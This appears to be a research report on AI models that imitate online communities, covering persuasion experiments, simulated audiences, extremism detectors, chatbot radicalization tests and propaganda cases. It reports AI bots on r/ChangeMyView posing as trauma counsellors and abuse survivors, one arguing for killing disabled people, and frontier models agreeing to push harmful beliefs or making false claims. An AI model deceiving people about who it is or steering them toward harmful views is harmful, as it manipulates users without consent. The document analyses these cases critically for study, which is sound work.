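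Training data can also leave out a community's minority views. *Community-Cross-Instruct* used GPT-4o to write a single answer to each question for each forum, so the data doesn't show where members disagree. CommunityLM generates 1,000 answers but then averages them, which also hides disagreement.

Jiang and colleagues anticipated the criticism that a model might erase individual voices. They replied that their model is an entry point and no substitute for engaging with a community, which is a sensible limit on its use. They also called simpler methods "measurably more unfair" because they make more errors. This second defence is weak, since their model outperformed a surname search by only about one item in thirty.

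Survey answers offer a more direct way to teach a model how a group divides. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict the share of a group that would choose each answer, using 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records of how particular groups answered them. This reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, which still left more than half of the gap. The approach also worked on surveys and groups that were absent from the training data.

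A model tuned on survey answers is more useful to a pollster than one tuned on posts, because it is tuned to predict the spread of opinion and doesn't depend on who posts most. It is also less useful to a propagandist, who could use its predictions to choose a message but couldn't get forum slang from it. However, pollsters seldom survey the members of a single forum. A scholar who wants a faithful model of one would first have to put some of the survey questions to its members, then check the model against their answers.

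## Whether imitating an audience helps to persuade it

A model can imitate a forum well and still be bad at persuading its members. People who want to persuade a group can use a community model to write their messages or to simulate an audience for testing slogans. Writing messages requires the model to sound like a member, while simulating an audience requires it to react to slogans as members would. It may not learn those reactions from members' posts, which mostly show what they already think.

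### A tuned model on r/ChangeMyView

The closest thing to a direct test of a tuned speaker is an experiment that researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran secretly between November 2024 and March 2025. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider or modify their opinion, so the forum has a record of which arguments worked.

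The researchers, who have not revealed their names, described their method in the draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised reply, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind, which the researchers called "community aligned", came from a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas.

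The rest of the process was the same for all three. The software generated 16 drafts, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner. An account posing as an ordinary user then posted it after a random delay of around 15 minutes. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that had not since been deleted.

| Reply | Written by | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
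|---|---|---|---|
| Community aligned | Tuned GPT-4o | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The same three models | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Human baseline | Forum users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The model tuned on the forum's winning arguments did about half as well at persuading people as models without that training. Giving a model information about the poster made no detectable difference.

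### How much the gap can bear

The draft does not give the size of each group. If the 478 posts divided equally, each kind of reply had about 159, and the published confidence intervals fit groups of that size. The tuned model then earned about 14 deltas and the generic replies about 27. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With rates of 0.090 and 0.168 and n = 159, the standard error of the gap is 0.037. The gap is 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 15 points. If one of the generic replies' 27 deltas had gone to the tuned model instead, the gap would not have been statistically significant. This is modest evidence that the tuned model was less persuasive than the generic replies, and better evidence that it was not much more persuasive.

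Even if the gap is real, tuning may not have caused it. Three models wrote the generic replies and only one wrote the tuned ones. Claude or Llama may have argued better than GPT-4o, and drafts from three models probably vary more, which gives the tournament a better choice of drafts. A fair test would have compared tuned GPT-4o with untuned GPT-4o, and would have needed roughly 280 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. Reddit allowed the moderators to release 1,532 of the comments, but *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) notes that the archive does not record which model or condition produced each one. Nobody can therefore use those comments to work out whether tuning caused the gap.

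The training data may also have limited the tuned model's persuasiveness. A model can learn from comments that won deltas how successful commenters write, but not how they differ from unsuccessful ones. If both groups usually open with a polite concession, the model learns to do the same, whether or not this changes anyone's mind.

The missing posts are a bigger worry. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%, and a post can disappear after its author has read the replies. If people tended to delete posts when no reply had impressed them, all three success rates are too high. In the extreme case, where no deleted post produced a delta, the combined rate for the machine replies would fall from 14.6% to 6.6%. If one kind of reply prompted more deletions than another, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

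The comparison with humans was not randomised. People chose which posts to answer, and the baseline counts every direct reply, including lazy ones, whereas each machine reply was selected from 16 drafts. The result did hold up when the researchers allowed for how quickly the bots answered. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, the study also had no controls for other bots, so some of the "human" comments may have come from machines.

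The bots also posted false claims about themselves. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the released comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity, and that 65% appealed to personal experience. An honest person who has never worked in a hospital can't argue from experience of working in one. Some of the bots' lead over people may therefore be due to false claims more than skill.

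Research on r/ChangeMyView is of limited use for understanding ideological groups. The subreddit's members share a way of arguing but hold a wide range of opinions, and unlike the regulars of a partisan forum, they have asked strangers to change their minds.

### Testing on people who were not told

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on April 26. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, listed some of the roles the bots had played, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions for the model that profiled posters falsely stated that the posters had given informed consent and that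 the model need not worry about privacy.

The draft paper says that the university's ethics committee approved the study, which overstates the committee's support. In April 2024 the researchers submitted a project of four studies, and the committee called the Reddit one "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice was to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) states that the law does not require ethical review outside health research, but it lists studies with deceived or unaware subjects among those that can cause harm.

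The moderators also say that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it. If so, the committee never reviewed the tuned model. The university later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible.

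The researchers argued that asking for consent would have ruined the test, which needed unsuspecting readers because real propagandists don't announce themselves. They considered r/ChangeMyView an ethical place to find such readers because its users ask for opposing arguments. They said that a person had reviewed every comment and that none advocated a harmful position. The last claim is hard to accept, because The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one of the bots argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

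The moderators replied that members had come to debate with people, and that as moderators they would have refused permission. They had helped other researchers who asked first, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who thought the forum itself had suffered, because members who cannot trust that they are talking to people may stop talking. Zurich's data-protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo asked her.

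The critics have the stronger case on consent, because the researchers hid both the study and which replies came from a machine, and their argument justifies hiding only the latter. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, two misinformation scholars cited by Swissinfo, accept that researchers must sometimes disguise a study's purpose, since people behave differently when they expect to be misled. But they hold that participants should know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data.

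However, the moderators overstated their case when they said that the research "demonstrates nothing new". Most earlier experiments used paid participants who knew they were being observed, and a test on old posts cannot show whether the poster would have changed their mind. The question was good, but the study was poorly designed to answer it, which also makes the deception harder to excuse.

The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but the university at first told the moderators that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, dropped their plan to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One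 of them reported dozens of death threats in a message quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

Since then, the Zurich committee has promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. Reddit, which says it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, has refined its detection tools. It planned to label the profiles of permitted automated accounts from March 31, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. It also asks accounts that behave like bots to prove that a human is present, for instance with a face scan or a passkey, as Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports. These measures would catch a careless operator, but the Zurich team had a person approve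 every comment, and that person could have passed a face scan.

Later experiments show that a study can obtain consent and still be realistic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part but did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate and corrected the false claims before anyone left. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) proposes running such tests on a separate discussion site whose users sign a consent form. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) suggests using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run their own feeds and moderation tools.

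### Writing as a partisan

The evidence on political voices comes from a model that researchers prompted rather than tuned. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to argue using the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, but without naming a party. Their 4,955 American participants were split almost evenly between the two parties. Participants outside the control group each read three messages, on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deporting immigrants. All three came from the same kind of author, and they were either all for or all against. If imitation helps, a message that sounds Republican should shift Republicans' views more than one in GPT-4's ordinary voice.

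Overall, a voice that matched the reader's party was no more persuasive than the ordinary voice. On a 100-point scale, it did 1.2 points better when arguing for a position and 1.3 points worse when arguing against one. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

A matching voice beat the opposing party's voice in two cases, by 4.3 points for messages claiming that American elections are rigged and by 3.7 points for messages against vaccine mandates. On vaccine mandates it did no better than the ordinary voice, which suggests that the opposing party's voice put readers off more than their own party's voice won them over. On rigged elections it beat the ordinary voice by 2.6 points, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

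The imitation may have been too weak to test whether it helps persuasion. Participants identified the intended party only 46% of the time. They might recognise it more often in a tuned model's messages, since tuning improves partisan tone, and real propagandists would not avoid party labels as GPT-4 had to. The study also used only three messages for each issue, position and kind of author, so one unusually good or bad message could shift an average.

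Even without imitating its audience, GPT-4 wrote messages that were more persuasive than those of eight political consultants, by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 points when arguing against one. All eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4's lead came from the right-leaning messages, which the consultants may have written without much conviction. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive.

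### Training a model to persuade

The Zurich method of tuning a model on arguments that had worked also added little persuasive power in a much larger study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults who had given informed consent. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

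The researchers trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This added 0.26 points to an average effect of 7.3 points, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

In the second, they trained a separate reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the Llama model generated at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points. It raised the smallest Llama, which has 8 billion weights, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, 0.6 points on average.

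The reward model is in effect a simulated audience inside the persuading system. It was trained on measurements of how people's opinions changed, including in conversations that failed to persuade, while the fine-tuned model was trained only on successful ones. Forum posts contain no such measurements, so a community model trained on them resembles the fine-tuned model, which did not work.

Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the share of claims rated accurate by 4.9 percentage points, while the reward model lowered it by 2.2 points. The most persuasive instruction, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as it could. But with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to supply facts reduced the share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% with other instructions.

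People seem to have been persuaded by the amount of apparent evidence rather than by lies. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce more apparent evidence probably also makes more mistakes.

Untailored conversations had an effect of 8.5 points, and tailoring the argument to the listener added only 0.4. Similarly, personalised and generic replies on r/ChangeMyView were about equally persuasive. Telling the model to recast an argument in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. This matters for community models because a group's moral language is among the things tuning captures best.

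All these figures come from people who had agreed to a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the conversation has to arise naturally. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 people to hold at least ten conversations a week with it. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

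Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If a payment of $1,500 a month had been put to a vote, the shifts in support would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden version had few chances to work. Even after Velez and colleagues added prompts that encouraged users to discuss economics, 40% of users never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income.

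The posters on r/ChangeMyView were closer to the people in the open conversation, since they had asked for an argument. On an ordinary forum, a speaker first has to get members to listen, and a convincing imitation might help by making a stranger look like a regular. None of these experiments measured that benefit, which may be a propagandist's best reason to tune a model.

### The model as a test audience

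Simulated audiences appeal to researchers and campaigns because they are cheap and require no one's consent. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social-science experiments. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), these included unpublished experiments, whose results the model could hardly have memorised, and in many cases GPT-4 was more reliable than human experts.

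More recent work uses tuned models. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The best was SOCRATES, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On experiments absent from the training data, it came 26% closer to the real spread of answers than the untuned version and did 13% better than GPT-4o. Binz and colleagues had earlier tuned a Llama model, Centaur, on data from 160 experiments, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that this tuning consistently made its simulations more accurate.

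It is easier to match people's answers than to predict how a message will change them. Suppose a forum's members rate the fuel duty at 20 out of 100 on average, and one slogan would raise this to 26 and another to 21. A simulated forum might start at 20, then give 22 after the first slogan and 25 after the second. It would match the members' initial average exactly, but anyone relying on it would choose the less effective slogan. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The objection applies to SOCRATES, since a model can get closer to the spread of answers just by learning how people usually respond. It applies even more to community models such as CommunityLM, which researchers have tested on what a group thinks but never on what would change its mind.

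A campaign also needs a particular kind of accuracy. If it tests k slogans on a model and uses the one with the highest predicted effect, its expected gain over picking a slogan at random is

gain = r × σ × E(k)

σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the slogans' true effects, r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and E(k) is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 when k is 12. The formula assumes the effects and predictions follow normal distributions. If σ is one point and r is 0.5, which are invented but plausible figures, the campaign gains 0.8 points. If r is zero, the campaign gains nothing, even if the model sounds realistic.

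The relevant test is how well a model's predictions correlate with measured effects among a dozen similar slogans on the same subject. GPT-4's good record comes from many kinds of experiments, where some treatments work and others plainly don't, so they are much easier to rank. A model could rank them well and still do no better than chance at choosing the more persuasive of two ways to call a tax fair.

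Predictions may also be worst on the subjects that ideological groups care about. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that its system got about 18% of the conclusions wrong on almost every attempt, and that it did poorly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Researchers could better test a simulated forum by recruiting real members, with their consent, showing each of them one slogan at random, and comparing the resulting ranking of slogans with rankings from a tuned model, a prompted model and a few experienced campaigners.

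The researchers who built these tools have mostly published them despite the risk of misuse. Kolluri and colleagues put their data, models and code online. The partisan role-play team published its prompts and messages, but the prompts were only a few sentences long, so they revealed little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* warned that people with limited computing power could train highly persuasive models to promote radical ideologies, and its code is also public. However, its reward model for choosing replies was trained through OpenAI's tuning service, which lets customers use a tuned model but doesn't give them the weights.

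Open release is easy to defend for SOCRATES, which was trained on data from participants in published experiments and does not imitate any particular forum. It would be harder to defend for a model that imitated the members of one extremist forum and could reliably rank messages by their appeal to them, because a recruiter could use that ranking as easily as a counsellor trying to draw members away.

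## Whether the models help to prevent radicalization

Counter-radicalization is the work of detecting, preventing or reversing a person's movement towards violent extremism. Helping with this work would be the strongest reason to build models of extremist groups. Millar (2026), in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI*, expresses the common hope that the capabilities extremists can use for propaganda, recruitment and evasion can also support prevention. But most of the tools researchers have tested either label text or are ordinary chatbots given a prompt, and hardly any of the tests measured whether people became less likely to turn violent.

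### Decoding a forum's slang

Extremist groups develop slang that outsiders, including moderators, struggle to follow. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models understand it. The researchers collected 19.4 million public posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one, and share them only with verified researchers. They gave six tasks to eight models, seven of which were general chat models from 2023 and 2024 that they prompted but did not train.

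In the first task, the chat models judged whether a word was part of a forum's slang. Experts on the two groups had already labelled 3,050 candidate words from each forum. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that really are slang) with recall (the share of the slang that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

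The best model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, scored 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. The Incels words were easier partly because 570 of the 1,401 slang terms reuse a few common parts, such as the ending "-cel". Without those terms, the best score fell to 71.0%. Telling the models which forum and ideology the words came from, with some examples of what counted as slang, added about ten points. Adding real posts made most models flag more of the slang, but also more ordinary words.

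Posts helped much more when Llama-3.3 had to explain a term. It explained 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when given only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. On Stormfront it reached 73.5%, perhaps because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols, which readers can't work out from context.

Some of the errors could cause a moderator who relied on the translations to miss a threat. In one Incels post, Llama translated a term for suicide as starting a romance, and a term for the mass murder of women as extreme distress or rage.

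These results support giving moderators a prompted chatbot and a good supply of example posts. They do not show that moderators need a model that writes like the forum's members. However, de Kock and colleagues did not test such a model, and it might do better on Stormfront's acronyms.

### Teaching a model to label posts

De Kock and colleagues did train their eighth model on the forums, but it was an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and is better suited to labelling than to writing. They first trained it to guess hidden words in the posts from the words on either side. They then trained it on labelled texts, mostly jihadist and alt-right, to grade how radical a text was and how urgently intervention was needed.

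The table gives the encoder's scores in English. Each is an F1 averaged over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Forum posts used in training | Need for intervention | Degree of radicalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| Best result with a second task | 69.0 | 62.1 |

The last row comes from encoders that learned another task at the same time, such as naming the text's ideology. The improvements are useful but small. There were only 2,650 labelled English texts, and the researchers set aside at most 530 of them for the final test, so a different selection could easily move a score by two points. Their significance tests compare five training runs, which accounts for random variation in training but apparently not in the choice of test texts. It is also odd that Incels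 posts helped with the first task and Stormfront posts didn't, since the test material was closer to Stormfront's ideology.

Training on a group's posts can improve detection without producing a model that writes propaganda. That is a good reason to let researchers collect extremist posts, but it does not by itself justify training a model to generate text from them.

In *FASCIST-O-METER*, Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues (2025) built another classifier from extremist posts. Crowd workers labelled about a thousand posts from Stormfront and Iron March as neo-fascist or not. Iron March is a defunct forum whose entire database, including private messages, was leaked.

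The label is disputable because Garrido Veliz and colleagues treat "Trumpism" as an example of neo-fascist politics. A platform that removed posts on that basis would be taking sides in an argument about a mainstream party. The harmless examples also came from the two extremist forums, so the classifier's data included none of the ordinary conversation that makes up most of a general platform.

### Why most flags can be wrong

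When extremist posts are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose 1 post in 2,000 on a platform is extremist, and a detector catches 95% of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million posts, 500 are extremist and the detector catches 475. It also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless posts. Only 475 of the 10,470 flagged posts, or about 4.5%, are extremist.

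In general, if a share *b* of posts is extremist, the detector catches a share *c* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = bc ÷ [bc + (1 − b)f]

On a forum where half of the posts were extremist, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. A test on such a forum is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform on a large social network. Catching more of the extremist posts there would barely help, since only 4.8% of the flags would be right even if the detector caught every one. For half of its flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 2,100 harmless posts.

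If a second detector had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently of the first, it could check the flagged posts. It would keep 451 of the extremist posts and 100 of the harmless ones, so 82% of the remaining flags would be right. But two detectors trained on similar posts tend to make the same mistakes. Both might flag a teenager for writing "looksmaxxing", an incel word for improving one's appearance that has since spread on TikTok.

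Whether 4.5% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged posts. It could help a moderation team, which would have to read 10,470 posts instead of a million. But if police opened a file on whoever wrote each flagged post, they would investigate about 21 harmless posts for every extremist one.

### Machine-written examples

Classifiers need labelled examples, and labelling extremist posts is slow and distressing work. A language model can write the examples instead. In *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write about 274,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. For some of them, the researchers used a classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that the classifier misjudged. Existing hate-speech classifiers became substantially better at recognising hateful text written by people after the researchers trained them on these statements.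 ToxiGen is the best evidence for synthetic training data, but the researchers only had to prompt GPT-3, not tune it on a hateful forum.

Later results are more mixed. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Casula and colleagues studied synthetic data made by paraphrasing real posts. Training on this data could make classifiers more reliable on posts from new sources. But when the researchers checked 3,500 examples by hand, they found that paraphrasing had changed the proportion of hateful posts and removed many references to particular groups. A classifier trained on such data could improve on average while getting worse at protecting some of those groups.

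A generator tuned on the forum might keep more of those details. But anyone who can tune it already has real posts from the forum and usually lacks labels for them. De Kock and colleagues had millions of posts and still needed experts to explain what the words meant. A tuned generator would be more useful to a team that cannot legally share its real posts and wants to share invented ones instead. The team would first need to remove any that copy real posts, since CommunityLM's two models often repeated their training tweets.

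There is also an argument for including extremist text in the training data of general models. Developers often filter out toxic text so that their models will not produce it, but De Kock and colleagues argue that this also makes the models worse at understanding extremists. They did not test this by comparing filtered and unfiltered models. Longpre and colleagues had already made that comparison in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* and found that filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text.

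In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained small models, each with about a billion weights, from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan. Models trained on more 4chan text initially produced more toxic text, but they also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, a pattern of activity that overlapped less with other concepts. The researchers could therefore suppress that pattern as the models generated text, with less damage to their other abilities. After this correction, models trained on roughly 10% 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on clean text alone.

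This result is promising for a company that runs its own model and can apply the correction every time. It is less reassuring for open-weight models, because a user who leaves out the correction gets the more toxic version. The result also concerns toxic language in general, which a recruiter can avoid. Li and colleagues did not test whether their models resisted recruiters.

### Testing chatbots for radicalization risk

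Detectors on public platforms miss what people say to a chatbot in private. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation says that private conversations with AI have fewer of the checks and balances found on other platforms. The Foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook.

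In November 2026, the Foundation presented Elevate, a benchmark it used to test 11 chatbots. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice explained the design to Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. Elevate covers the stage when a person is still forming a motive, whereas previous safety tests had concentrated on whether a chatbot would help plan attacks, make propaganda or develop weapons. In some scenarios the user looks for information, and the chatbot should notice the risk and hold back part or all of the answer. In others the user vents a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid pushing the user further into an ideology.

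Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a method that uses simulated users, which the Foundation developed with its partner Digital Public Square. The team writes opening messages based on open-source research into extremists. A panel that includes practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism checks that the messages are realistic. AI then helps to play the user. The conversations last several turns because a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Human and AI judges score the whole conversation, and the team compares their scores, treating the experts' scores as the standard.

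A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice defended this rule by arguing that people disagree about where harm begins, and that requiring unanimity would hide the disagreement. The choice greatly affects borderline cases. If each of three judges independently had a 40% chance of failing a conversation, a majority would fail it 35% of the time, but all three would fail it only 6% of the time. Elevate's scores therefore depend on a judgement about how cautious a chatbot should be, and someone who worries more about censorship could reasonably want more judges to agree before a chatbot fails.

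*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, gives a sense of how much chatbots differ. ISD had human analysts play the users instead of simulating them. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that Arya, the chatbot of the far-right social network Gab, gave higher-risk responses 162 times out of 180 and sometimes added conspiracy theories that the user had not asked for. Mainstream chatbots gave higher-risk responses about once in 30 replies. Companion chatbots were generally more likely to validate what the user said.

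If each reply independently had a one in 30 chance of being higher-risk, a conversation of 20 replies would have a 49% chance of including at least one such reply. In practice, higher-risk replies probably cluster, so some users would see several and many would see none. Arya's result doesn't show that tuning is needed to produce an extremist chatbot, because its instructions could explain the result. In 2024, users got Arya to print those instructions, which included one to regard accounts of the Holocaust as exaggerated.

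A new version of a model can also be less safe than the one before it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research group FAR.AI in February 2026, tested whether models would try to talk a user into harmful beliefs when asked to. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request, including ones about mass murder, whereas its predecessor had attempted about 35% of them. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, so these figures are mainly a reason to repeat the tests with every release.

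Community models could most plausibly help prevent radicalization by simulating users in chatbot tests. A simulated user who sounds like a textbook extremist makes the danger obvious, so a chatbot might pass the test and still fail with a real person who only hints at extremist views. A model tuned on members' posts could produce such hints, but it could also mislead testers, because people presumably write differently to a chatbot than to friends on a forum. Researchers could test this by asking former extremists to hold the same conversations, then checking whether the chatbot's failure rate with them is closer to its rate with tuned models or with models only prompted to play extremists.

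### Training practitioners

Practitioners could rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated extremist. The nearest working example comes from suicide prevention. In 2021, the Trevor Project, an American charity for LGBTQ young people, began training its counsellors with a chatbot that played Riley, an anxious teenager. The chatbot's developers tuned GPT-2 on transcripts of practice role-plays, so the model learned how a client talks to a counsellor. A charity that works with young extremists could train a chatbot the same way without using forum posts, but it should first check that counsellors who practised with the chatbot do better with real clients than those who practised with a colleague.

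In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for imitating extremists, since it measures a lasting change in real people. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and giving up a conspiracy theory is very different from leaving a violent movement. GPT-4 was also prompted rather than tuned for the task, and it presented evidence against what the person believed.

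### Police personas

Police have paid for simulated extremists too. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported that the American company Massive Blue sells police forces a product called Overwatch, which uses AI personas to talk to suspects online and by text message. According to documents the reporters obtained, the personas included a child for sex offenders to approach, a college protester and a "radicalized" activist, whom the company described as a lonely, divorced woman of 36 with an interest in baking. Such descriptions would be enough to prompt a chatbot, so they don't establish whether Massive Blue tuned any model on activists' posts.

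Pinal County in Arizona had agreed to pay $360,000 for the service. Its sheriff's office told the reporters the investigations were still under way and had not yet led to arrests. The company declined to discuss details, saying doing so could endanger investigations and victims. Yuma County, also in Arizona, had tried the product for $10,000 and stopped using it because it did not meet the county's needs.

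Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, asked what problem the personas were meant to solve. He was not worried about student protesters, and suggested that a protester persona would mainly violate their right to free speech. Base rates support his objection, because hardly any protesters are planning violence and most people who reply to such a persona will therefore have done nothing wrong. Software can also approach far more of them than an undercover officer could.

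The police have a better argument for the child persona than for the activist persona, because an adult who tries to arrange sex with a child is already committing a crime. Officers have also posed as children online for decades. The activist persona has to earn the trust of someone whose opinions are legal, and the obvious way to do that is to agree with them. Elevate's judges would fail an ordinary chatbot for endorsing a violent ideology to a user with a grievance, but a persona convincing enough to infiltrate an extremist group would have to come close to endorsing one. If the person it was talking to was still undecided, the police could help to radicalize them.

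## What propagandists have used, and what tuning added

Arizona's police personas may have been ordinary chatbots given a character description, and most documented AI propaganda has used models in much the same way. Tuned models have been used on live forums, but in Kilcher's prank bots and the secret Zurich study. There is solid evidence that propagandists have prompted models, good evidence that one large network used an uncensored model, and very little evidence that propagandists have tuned their own.

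| Case | What is established | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly, a fake American news site (2023) | Operators prompted a commercial model | How much of the extra output the model caused |
| CopyCop, a Russian network of fake sites (2025) | Operators ran and prompted their own model, probably an uncensored Llama 3 | Whether anyone tuned it on Russian state media |
| Russian and Iranian campaigns reported by OpenAI (October 2026) | Operators prompted ChatGPT | Whether they also used other models |
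| Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab | Gab gave it ideological instructions | Whether Gab also tuned it |
| Enoch, the chatbot of the video platform Brighteon | Its maker advertises special training | What the training consisted of |
| Uncensored AI, a commercial chatbot | It often asserts conspiracy theories | Whether instructions or training produce them |
| FireEye's defensive test (2019) | Researchers tuned GPT-2 on Russian troll tweets | Whether any propagandist did the same |

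### DCWeekly's switch to GPT-3

DCWeekly posed as a news site in Washington. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion. The site had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social-media users, including members of Congress, repeated the invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

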